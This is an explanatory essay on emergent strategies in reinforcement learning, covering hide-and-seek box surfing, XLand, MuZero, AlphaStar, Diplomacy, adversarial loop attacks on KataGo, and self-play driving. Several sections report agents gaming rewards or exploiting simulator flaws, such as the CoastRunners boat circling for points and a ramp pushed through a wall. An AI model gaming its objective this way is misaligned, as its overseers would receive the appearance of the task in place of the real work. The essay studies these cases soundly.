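The seekers first learned to chase, and the hiders learned to run away. A hider that only runs is in view for much of the game, and its whole team loses a point for each step it is seen.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts. During the preparation phase, they pushed boxes together, or against walls and doorways, and locked them in place. A closed fort blocked every line of sight, so the seekers lost a point at every step, and running faster or searching more thoroughly no longer helped.

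It took the seekers another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against the fort, run up it and drop inside. The reward may explain part of the delay. Against a perfect fort, nearly everything a seeker does earns the same −144, so PPO has nothing to reinforce until a seeker happens to get over the wall.

Seekers could use ramps to climb into forts, but within roughly 10 million more games the hiders learned to secure the ramps before building. They dragged them to the edge of the arena and locked them, or took them inside the fort. Since seekers can't undo a hider's lock, this appeared to take away their only means of climbing.

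After about 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, move onto the box, and ride it to the fort, where they could look over the wall. OpenAI calls this "box surfing". It was possible because the hiders had made the ramps immovable, but the seekers could still climb them. Baker and colleagues write that they "originally believed defending against ramp use would be the last stage", and for some 270 million games they would have looked right.

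In the last stage, the hiders also locked all the boxes before the seekers could reach them, and the seekers found no way to counter this. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that this stage came after 458 million games.

According to Quanta Magazine, the OpenAI team had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts, and none of the first four stages surprised them. But box surfing did, and Baker said of it, "We were not expecting that to happen." OpenAI likewise described some of the six strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported".

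The forts, the best-known result, were emergent but anticipated, since the designers had included boxes, locks and a preparation phase and had a fair idea how the boxes would be used. Box surfing was also emergent, but the designers had not anticipated it.

### Is box surfing tool use?

A hide-and-seek agent can ride a box across the floor by standing on it, grabbing it and moving. The "move" action applies an external force directly to the agent's body, whether or not it is touching the ground, so the box comes along. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor by pulling at it, because the push of their feet cancels the pull.

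Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting a bug in the simulator, which seems slightly too strong. MuJoCo worked as the designers had specified, and a robot with a propeller could do the same in a real room. The designers had overlooked a consequence of their own rule about movement.

Another discovery is much better described as a bug, because it depended on the simulator failing to keep walls solid. Some hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall, where the seekers could never reach it.

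Pushing a ramp through the wall served the same purpose as dragging it to the edge and locking it, which OpenAI counts as the fourth stage of emergent strategy. PPO reinforces both because both raise the hiders' score. They differ in whether the designers wanted them, and the agents received no information about that in training.

Box surfing is both tool use and an exploit. The seekers used one object to get onto another, then used the second to see over an obstacle, which is tool use by any ordinary standard. They could do this only because the rules the designers wrote did not match the world the designers had in mind.

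### Other exploits

Exploits of this sort are much older than the hide-and-seek experiment. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results, many of them exploits, from researchers who work on digital evolution. In this method, a computer makes many slightly altered copies of a program, keeps those that score best, and repeats. It isn't reinforcement learning, but in these cases too, the score and the simulated world shaped the programs' behavior without human examples.

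In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures, including their bodies, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or move like snakes. Instead, they grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high average speed over such a short time. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, some twitched small body parts very quickly. The simulator's simple method of calculating motion from one time step to the next was inaccurate for such fast movements, and the accumulated errors added energy that drove the creatures through the water at impossible speeds.

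Later cases look the same. Soft robots in another simulator shrank to a few cells because the program simulated small bodies in coarser time steps. Their undersides sank into the floor between steps, and the simulator corrected this by pushing them up, which made them vibrate along the ground. In the video game NERO, robots that were supposed to learn to walk around walls learned to wiggle straight up them.

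The best-known exploit by a reinforcement learning agent relied on a game's scoring rules, not on faulty physics. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

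Suppose the whole course has 40 targets, and the lagoon has three that return every five seconds. A boat that circles there for ten minutes hits 360, so training would settle on circling. DeepMind (2020) explains this as a case of "reward shaping", in which designers add rewards along the way because the final goal alone is too hard to learn from. The added rewards can change which policy is best, as they did here.

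Dharna and colleagues separate exploits of the reward from exploits of the environment. The boat's policy earned a high reward, but the reward didn't capture what the designers wanted. The seekers on their boxes did what the designers wanted, by means the designers hadn't thought of. Both problems can occur in the same research project. Agents in a StarCraft II battle simulation earned points for damaging the enemy's shields, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. In experiments without those extra rewards, the agents learned to leave the zone in which they had control, because the game's built-in program then took over their units and fought fairly well.

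Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The endless running in hide-and-seek is an example, because OpenAI fixed it by changing both the arena and the reward.

These failures are better evidence against the training-data objection than the forts are. People build forts, so a reader might wonder whether the agents had learned from a human example. Nobody has demonstrated how to pass a ramp through a solid wall, which is possible only because of a quirk in the simulator, so the agents must have learned it there.

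These anecdotes are weaker evidence of how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 that researchers had sent in, and people don't send in anecdotes about uneventful training runs. They also define surprise as part of the experimenter's "subjective experience", and warn that outcomes look obvious once someone has explained them. Box surfing, for example, seems obvious once you know that agents can push themselves while off the ground.

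### What the stages depended on

In OpenAI's experiments, how many of the six stages appeared depended partly on the batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update of the network. With batches of 8,000 or 16,000, the agents never reached the fourth stage, ramp defence, in the number of games allowed. With 32,000 or more, they reached it after about the same number of games whatever the batch size, though training took less time with larger batches. Baker and colleagues report that reaching ramp defence in the standard setup took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, and 34 hours.

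Someone who had tried only the smaller batches could reasonably have concluded that hide-and-seek doesn't lead to ramp defence. Failing to find emergent behaviour in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that it can't emerge. The summary "simple rules produced tool use" also leaves out batch size, a large part of the explanation.

In the full game, the walls, the number of players and the starting places changed from one game to the next. When Baker and colleagues reduced this randomness, fewer of the stages appeared, and some hiders used cruder strategies, such as running away with a box as a moving shield. A likely reason is that a memorised escape route can be good enough in an arena that never changes, but a hider that faces a new layout every game needs a strategy that works in most of them.

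The number of elongated boxes also affected which stages appeared, probably because a few long boxes can close off a space where the same number of cubes would leave gaps.

The locking rule had an even more direct effect on what was worth learning. If seekers could undo the hiders' locks, or if nobody could lock anything, seekers could take a fort apart and would not need ramps. Ramps became valuable because the designers' rules made locked forts impossible to dismantle but possible to climb into. These design choices narrowed down the strategies that could earn reward, although the reward itself did not specify any of them.

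### How general was the skill?

"Tool use" suggests something an agent could take to a new problem. OpenAI tested this in two ways.

To test whether competition was needed, OpenAI also trained agents by rewarding curiosity, another method that requires no human examples. It counted how often an agent had been in each situation and rewarded the agent for reaching rare ones. When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes around, but in what OpenAI calls "a seemingly undirected fashion". When it covered everything that the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the curiosity-driven agents handled the boxes even less purposefully.

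This compares how behaviour looks to people, who recognise a fort more readily than an unusual scattering of boxes. The curious agents did what they were rewarded for, since every new arrangement of boxes was equally good. The result does show that the arena and its objects weren't enough to produce forts. Enclosed spaces also had to be useful, and in this experiment the opposing team made them useful.

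Rewards for novelty can also go wrong in ways unrelated to objects. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that played the video game *Pokémon Red* and earned a reward for every screen unlike those it had seen before. It quickly left its first room, then stopped in the starting town beside animated water and flowers because their constant small changes kept producing "new" screens. Its programmer had to raise the threshold for novelty before it explored further.

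OpenAI also tested transfer by training the hide-and-seek network further on five new tasks in the same kind of world. The team compared it with a network first trained on curiosity and one that started from random weights.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result after hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes move out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than after curiosity training |
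| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both other networks |
| Sequential lock | Lock several boxes in an order it had to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Blueprint construction | Move boxes onto marked places | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from random weights, but slightly slower to reach it |

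The most telling result is in the last row, where agents that had built shelters in millions of games learned to build one around a cylinder no faster than a network with no experience of boxes. The agents could move boxes precisely, as OpenAI points out, but they needed a great deal more training to use that skill in another context. OpenAI attributes this to the skills being "entangled" in the network with everything else about hide-and-seek. Igor Mordatch, a member of the team, told Quanta Magazine that although the behaviour seemed humanlike, it wasn't clear that the knowledge behind it was organised in a humanlike way.

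"Tool use" is a fair description of what the agents did in the game, but it is misleading if it suggests that they had the general idea of a tool. A person who has worked out how to wall off a doorway knows something about walls, whereas these agents had learned something closer to a very good routine for one game. The routine adapted to new layouts and numbers of players but not to a new purpose.

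Outside experts were divided at the time. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the company Nnaisense, saw "no groundbreaking methods" and thought that self-taught programs for complicated video games had already shown the same thing. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work was meant to imitate evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of people and some animals to solve unfamiliar problems. Judging by OpenAI's own transfer results, the hide-and-seek agents are more like creatures that evolution has fitted to one niche.

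### Tools in richer worlds

Two years later, DeepMind tried to train agents with the ability that Toussaint had asked about. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents from scratch in XLand, which generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The designers defined each game by combining simple conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the black pyramid" or "I can see my opponent". An agent received its goal in this form and earned 1 point for every time step in which the goal was met. A single agent played about 700,000 different games, and the system kept adjusting their difficulty to the agents' current abilities.

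In one test, the target was a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp to it. This could never happen in training, because the generator only built worlds whose parts were connected. The agent circled for a while and then began to throw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

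The agent did this with no further training. Stooke and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the throwing, although the result looks like invention. The agent may have been looking for a ramp underneath the objects, or it may have learned that moving objects around helps when nothing else works. Its internal forecast of future reward jumped once the slab was in place and the pyramid in view, so it apparently recognised the ramp, but this doesn't show that it had set out to make one.

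The failures favour the more modest interpretation, that the agents threw things around until something useful happened. They failed tests that required several ramps, one for each floor. An agent using this method will sometimes get one ramp in place, but rarely several in a row. They also failed when they had to bridge a chasm, because they fell in and couldn't get out to try again. No training world contained a place they couldn't escape, and they acted as though no such place existed.

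Hide-and-seek was among the games that Stooke and colleagues kept out of training, but the final agents played it competently. As hiders they ran up a ramp to the far side of a platform, and as seekers they stayed close behind their opponent. This behavior resembles the first stage of OpenAI's experiment more than any later one. The game wasn't entirely new to the agents, since their goal in training had often been to see an opponent who was busy with something else.

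XLand was a clear advance in transfer. Stooke and colleagues gave their agent about 30 minutes of extra training on each of a set of hand-written tasks, and its score rose from 39% to 77% of a generous upper limit. An agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. Hide-and-seek training had given only a slight advantage on three tasks out of five. The two sets of tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits OpenAI's guess that more varied worlds would lead to more reusable skills.

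*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes agents that gather materials and craft items in a shared world, where many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent needs materials to build a crafting table, and it needs a table to progress further. Agents in a group reached difficult achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal, more often than an agent on its own. An agent without the materials for a table could use one that another agent had left standing, and agents used their own tables less often than chance would predict. The group's higher success rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the agents learned from one another.

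The study's term for this, "collaborative tool sharing", overstates the cooperation, because no agent deliberately shares anything. An agent builds a table for its own use and leaves it behind, and the rules let any other agent use it. This is still a good example of a group doing better through an arrangement that none of its members had to learn as such.

*AgentGarten* (2026), the most direct sequel, has one hider and one seeker take turns in a version of the same physical world. Both run on a model already trained on web-scale data. They see the world as video images, act by writing short programs, and write down lessons for the next round after every five games. Hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10. These rounds correspond to at most 20 and 50 games, compared with about 25 million and 100 million at OpenAI.

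*AgentGarten* rightly cautions against treating these numbers as a measure of efficiency. The 2019 agents had to discover from scratch that objects block the view and that ramps lead upwards. A pretrained model already has the concept of a ramp before its first game. It still has to learn how to get a particular ramp up against a particular wall, and the seekers in *AgentGarten* did not always manage this on the first attempt. The model could well have also learned the winning strategies by reading about them, since descriptions of OpenAI's experiment, including the forts and ramps, had been on the web for seven years by then.

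## What designers supplied, and where learning from scratch fell short, 2018–2026

DeepMind gave AlphaZero no human games to learn from, but designers can supply knowledge in other ways. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, argued this within weeks of AlphaZero's first publication.

### Marcus's inventory

DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that it did nothing of the kind. He wrote the abilities of any person or machine as a function of four things:

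cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge, and hardly any algorithms beyond a rule for adjusting itself after a reward.

DeepMind's programmers gave their programs the rules and the layout of the board. They also wrote the tree search, so the programs did not have to learn it. The networks used convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector at every point on the board. This lets a network that learns a shape in one corner recognise it in another. Deciding to use rotated and reflected boards for Go but not for chess also required knowledge of both games. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper.

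Marcus contrasted AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned Atari games from the screen pixels, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules and no search. He assumed that the earlier program couldn't have reached a high level at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. He had no experiment to support this, but he made a testable prediction that DeepMind would probably do worse if it removed more of the human knowledge.

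### MuZero

Less than two years later, DeepMind removed a large part of what designers had supplied. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans ahead without a copy of the rules.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses three learned functions instead:

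s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns what the program has observed so far into s⁰, a large array of numbers. Given such an array and an imagined move a, g predicts the immediate reward r and produces a new array. Like AlphaZero's network, f then gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate v of the result. To consider a pawn move and the reply, AlphaZero would compute two real chess positions, while MuZero applies g twice and gets two arrays. The arrays only have to lead to good predictions and don't have to resemble a chessboard. Training adjusts all three functions together so that their predictions up to five moves ahead match the rewards, the results and the moves that the search preferred.

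MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. When it searched for 10 seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times longer than in training, it still played as well as a search that used the real rules. The same algorithm set a new record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them.

So Marcus's prediction was wrong about the rules. He had also expected a single system for both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's existing programs, but MuZero needed less than AlphaZero.

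MuZero still relied on much that its designers supplied. DeepMind kept the tree search and the convolutional layers. The practice games ran on a simulator that enforced the rules and declared the winner, and MuZero received a list of legal moves at the start of each search. For chess, DeepMind showed the network the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that required knowing the rules for draws. "Without the rules" therefore describes how MuZero plans, not the games it learned from.

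### What designer input can explain

Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. As he points out, no learning system could be, because every learning algorithm suits some problems better than others. It is harder to say what this implies about a particular strategy, such as the corner variation that AlphaGo Zero found and professionals had not known.

Designer input largely explains how the program could find such a variation at all. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, was far weaker without its search. Designer input explains much less about why the program settled on that variation. DeepMind kept the rules, the search and the network design the same throughout the training run, while the corner sequence the program played most often changed from a weak one to a standard invasion and then to the new variation. The program's experience changed during the run, but these inputs did not,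 so they can't by themselves explain the shift.

The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, because Go is a finite game without chance or hidden information. A critic could therefore argue that the variation was already in the rules. But that argument applies equally to every good move a person has played, and people don't credit the inventors of Go with those moves.

Attributing a strategy to designer input is informative when someone changes the input and the strategy changes too. OpenAI did this in hide-and-seek by changing who could unlock a box. MuZero, a similar experiment, showed that AlphaZero's level of play did not depend on building the game's rules into the search.

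### When wins are too rare to learn from

AlphaZero and MuZero learned board games from the final result alone. That is much harder in a long video game. In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" fight to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. A program that acts on every fourth frame makes about 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game, and it chooses each one from thousands of possible actions. If the only reward comes at the end, it's very hard to tell which decisions led to the result.

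OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for Dota 2, learned by self-play over ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, if the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned are counted as wins.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that team members who knew the game wrote OpenAI Five's reward function, which gave points for things players generally agree are good. Winning was worth 5 points, destroying one type of tower 4.5 and each unit of gold 0.006, so before some adjustments 1,000 gold was worth more than winning the game. A hero lost 1 point for dying and 0.15 points for every second in the wrong part of the map. Killing an enemy hero carried a penalty of 0.6 points because the gold and experience from the kill already earned so much.

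Hand-written scripts, rather than the program, chose which items to buy and which to keep at hand, when to improve each of a hero's abilities, and where to send the courier that delivers purchases. In training, OpenAI varied the shopping lists at random, using statistics about what people usually buy. Berner and colleagues say this was the only place where the system relied on data from human games.

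Gathering gold and destroying towers don't count as emergent, however skilfully the program did them, because OpenAI rewarded both directly. The purchases don't count either, because the program didn't learn to choose them.

OpenAI also ran a small experiment with a reward that depended only on winning or losing. The program learned far more slowly but reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, random play scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version that beat the champions scores 254. The program was weak early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights in the later stages. The shaped rewards therefore saved a great deal of training, but the experiment was too small to tell whether OpenAI could have reached champion level without them.

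The evidence from StarCraft II is much more discouraging for learning from scratch. DeepMind's AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to predict what people did in recorded games. That network alone played better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then raised it above 99.8% of them, but the training used human data throughout. It penalized the program for straying from the imitation network's choices and, in some games, rewarded it for following an opening strategy taken from a human game.

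To find out how much this contributed, Vinyals and colleagues removed the human data in stages, in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three races. With all the human data, AlphaStar reached an Elo rating of 1,540. It reached 1,400 without the opening strategies and 1,020 without either the opening strategies or the penalty, hardly better than the 936 it reached by imitation alone. With no human data, it reached 149. On the same scale, a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "very easy" opponent scores 418.

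Vinyals and colleagues explain the collapse with an example. Suppose a program has learned to fight reasonably well with ground troops. Aircraft help only if it completes a long and precise series of steps to build them and then flies them skilfully. A program that tries aircraft at random will do worse than before, so training steers it back to ground troops. From human games, it can learn that aircraft are worth building. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results, the team wrote that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. That judgement concerns the methods and computing power they had in 2019, and the figure of 149 comes from a shortened training run, but the team had little reason to exaggerate the need for human help.

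AlphaStar started from human games but did not play like a human. Diego Schwimer, a professional player, called its play "unimaginably unusual". A system trained on human games can evidently still find unanticipated strategies, as AlphaGo did with move 37. But the objection that a strategy came from the training data is harder to answer for these systems, because they did learn from human games.

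### Why self-play suits two-player games

StarCraft at least has one thing in common with chess and Go. It is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Games of this type have a property that makes human data unnecessary in principle. Let u(π, σ) be the first player's average result when that player follows strategy π and the opponent follows σ. Then there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

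max_π min_σ u(π, σ) = min_σ max_π u(π, σ) = v

A first player who uses the best π on the left-hand side will get at least v on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0, and the safe strategy is to choose each option a third of the time. Someone who does this breaks even on average against any opponent, without knowing anything about them. If self-play arrives at such a strategy, the same guarantee holds against humans, even if the program has never played one.

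Self-play doesn't always produce a strong player. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that favours rock and trains against itself will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, without ever settling on a strategy. DeepMind addressed this problem in StarCraft by training a league of agents, including some whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main ones.

The guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road in a country with no traffic law. Each driver can swerve to their own left or right, and both score 1 if they choose the same direction and 0 if they crash. Self-play will quickly settle on "always left" or "always right", and either gives a perfect score. But a driver from an "always left" training run will crash every time they meet one from an "always right" run. The reward doesn't favour either side, so more training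 won't help without information about what other drivers do.

### Diplomacy from scratch

The board game Diplomacy allows a direct comparison because people play it with either two players or seven. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write down their orders and reveal them together. One unit can support another's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly, and a player often needs support from a neighbour. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk.

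Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games or shaped rewards. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, far too many to examine, so DORA's network proposes a few. The program then estimates how players should mix them if each tries to do as well as possible against the others. It also makes small changes to promising orders and keeps the changes that do better, which lets it find moves the network would never have proposed.

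DORA played 26 games against top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, which is considered the harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The seven-player results were quite different. Bakhtin and colleagues had no human opponents for these tests, so they used programs that had learned from human games. SearchBot and DipNet came from earlier research, and the team trained a "hybrid" that improved by self-play but kept a network trained on human games to propose its moves. Each test put one agent against six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents would score about 14.3%.

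| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Hybrid | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |

DORA did better than average against DipNet, the weakest of the human-like players. But against SearchBot, the hybrid scored more than three times as much as DORA. When most of the players were copies of DORA, every other agent did very badly.

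The last row covers two DORA agents with the same design and reward, trained separately from different random starting points and without human games. Neither was weak, but they could not play well together. Each had apparently settled on its own conventions about who supports whom and where. This is the clearest evidence in this section about the limits of designer input. The designers supplied the same things to both runs, so that input cannot explain why their strategies differed.

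In 2018, Marcus named Diplomacy as a game that would demand more than Go, because players have to form coalitions. He thought it would require a built-in ability to reason about other minds. Bakhtin and colleagues' results support his doubt about AlphaZero's method but not necessarily his proposed solution, because the hybrid improved by starting from records of human play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) develops that approach further by penalizing the agent for departing from a model of human play while it learns to win.

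### Beating superhuman Go programs

DORA had a weakness even in a two-player zero-sum game, where learning from scratch ought to be safe. Bakhtin and colleagues trained new agents solely to beat its France-against-Austria champion, and the best of them won about 90% of the time.

The same thing was also possible in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an attacker from random weights on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improved. The attacker could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights.

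Wang and colleagues' first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search, and they blocked it with a simple rule about passing. They then trained a second attacker, which exploited a more serious weakness. It won more than 97% of its games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

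In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attack depends on getting KataGo to form a closed loop of stones around a small group of the attacker's own. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it's too late to save the loop, and loses a huge group at once.

Amateurs can easily beat the attacker, but its trick also works against other superhuman Go programs. Human experts have learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

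Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three ways to fix the problem.

KataGo's developer had already tried the most obvious defense. From December 2022, a small fraction of KataGo's practice games started from positions containing loops. The program stopped losing to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further and raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. A version of KataGo from May 2024, with still more of this training, lost 56% of its games to a new loop attack even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating positions.

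Next they trained the attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had practised against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of its games when the defender used a moderate amount of search.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which scans the board with a local pattern detector, with a vision transformer, which doesn't. Convolution was on Marcus's list of built-in structure, and it was a plausible cause of the weakness because a detector that covers only small areas might easily miss that a long chain of stones closes on itself. But the new program reached professional strength and still lost to the loop attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely remaining cause. They haven't shown this directly, which would require an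 equally strong program trained another way.

Self-play could leave such a gap because a program corrects a mistake when its opponent exploits it, and in self-play the opponent has the same weaknesses. If neither copy can handle loops, neither will attack one properly, and both can still become superhuman at the rest of the game. Tesauro had feared a similar problem in games without dice.

The attacks should lower our confidence in an unanticipated strategy supported only by wins in self-play, since those wins show that it works against opponents that play the same way. AlphaZero's sacrifices and TD-Gammon's opening play have better support, because the sacrifices also worked against Stockfish and the opening play did well in human tournaments. The attacks show that a program can discover things no human knew and still miss something a beginner can learn in minutes, but they don't suggest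 that AlphaZero's or TD-Gammon's strategies were unsound or borrowed from people.

### Driving

Driving combines the difficulties of the previous cases, because it's full of conventions and other road users are neither copies of the program nor opponents. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a system that learned to drive in simulation without human demonstrations. Its designers in effect wrote the conventions into the reward. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that GIGAFLOW drove naturally and cautiously only after they had tuned nine separate reward terms and randomised many features of the simulation.

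Cornelisse and colleagues tried a simpler reward: 1 point for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and nothing else. With only this to go on, a car might reasonably learn to drive backwards or on the wrong side. To prevent this, they trained a small network τ to imitate a sample of human driving, froze it, and used it as an anchor while a new policy π learned by self-play. Training reduces

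L = L_PPO + λ · E[ D_KL(τ ‖ π) ]

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning objective. D_KL measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the anchor's, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for that distance. The policy can still depart from human habits where doing so earns enough reward, so it can outperform its anchor, a rather poor imitator of humans.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained every policy for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. They then tested each one in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes not used in training, with the other vehicles repeating their recorded movements.

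| Human driving in the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more human data had little further effect on them. A leading imitation system, trained on 52 days of human driving, had an at-fault rate of 1.6%. Anchoring also reduced the share of at-fault collisions severe enough to carry a substantially higher risk of serious injury, from 23.3% to 2.0%. However, the anchored cars left the road about twice as often as those trained by pure self-play.

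The unanchored cars finished a trip in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored ones, and squeezed through narrow gaps. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute this to the discounting of later rewards.

These results come from simulation, and the recorded vehicles can't react to the car under test. In the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. Even the policy in the top row used some human data, because the starting positions and destinations came from recordings of real traffic. The human-like behavior is not emergent in the sense used here, despite the phrase "human-like autonomy emerges" in the paper's title, because the training objective explicitly pulls the policy towards human demonstrations.

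### The bet on experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, still expect learning from experience to prevail. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which they wrote together, argues that useful human data is running out and that a system that learns by imitating people will struggle to discover what people don't know. They want agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measured outcomes, such as a heart rate or an exam result, instead of a person's opinion of whether an action looks sensible.

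One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It generated about 100 million proofs, but it had started with around 100,000 that people had written. The rewards they propose would also involve designers, because somebody has to decide which measurements count and how much. Silver and Sutton suggest using people's feedback to adjust the mixture.

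In 2026 Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence, which Silver founded, set out to build systems that learn from experience instead of human data, in areas far beyond games. The results that make this seem possible, such as MuZero's and DORA's two-player victories, all come from simulators that can run millions of games and compute each outcome exactly. An agent that tries to improve people's health or exam results would get its rewards slowly and in small numbers, and it would have to deal with people who have their own conventions.

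## Human and new concepts inside AlphaZero, 2021–2025

AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals on about half of their moves, but a program could choose the same moves without having ideas like "influence" or "territory". Researchers likewise couldn't tell from AlphaZero's chess moves alone whether it had learned ideas like "material" or "king safety", so they had to look inside its neural network.

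### Reading concepts with a linear probe

For *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess several times and saved copies of the network as it learned. The team, mostly from DeepMind and Google, included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

The main part of the network has 20 layers. Each one turns the numbers it receives into 16,384 new numbers, or activations, which have no labels. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to predict a chess concept from one layer's activations:

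g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here each z is an activation, and training picks the weights w and the constant b that bring g(z) closest to the concept's true value over many positions. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to zero. Training changes only the probe, not AlphaZero's network. The probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can't work out king safety from the raw board. If it predicts king safety accurately, the network must already have done most of the computation.

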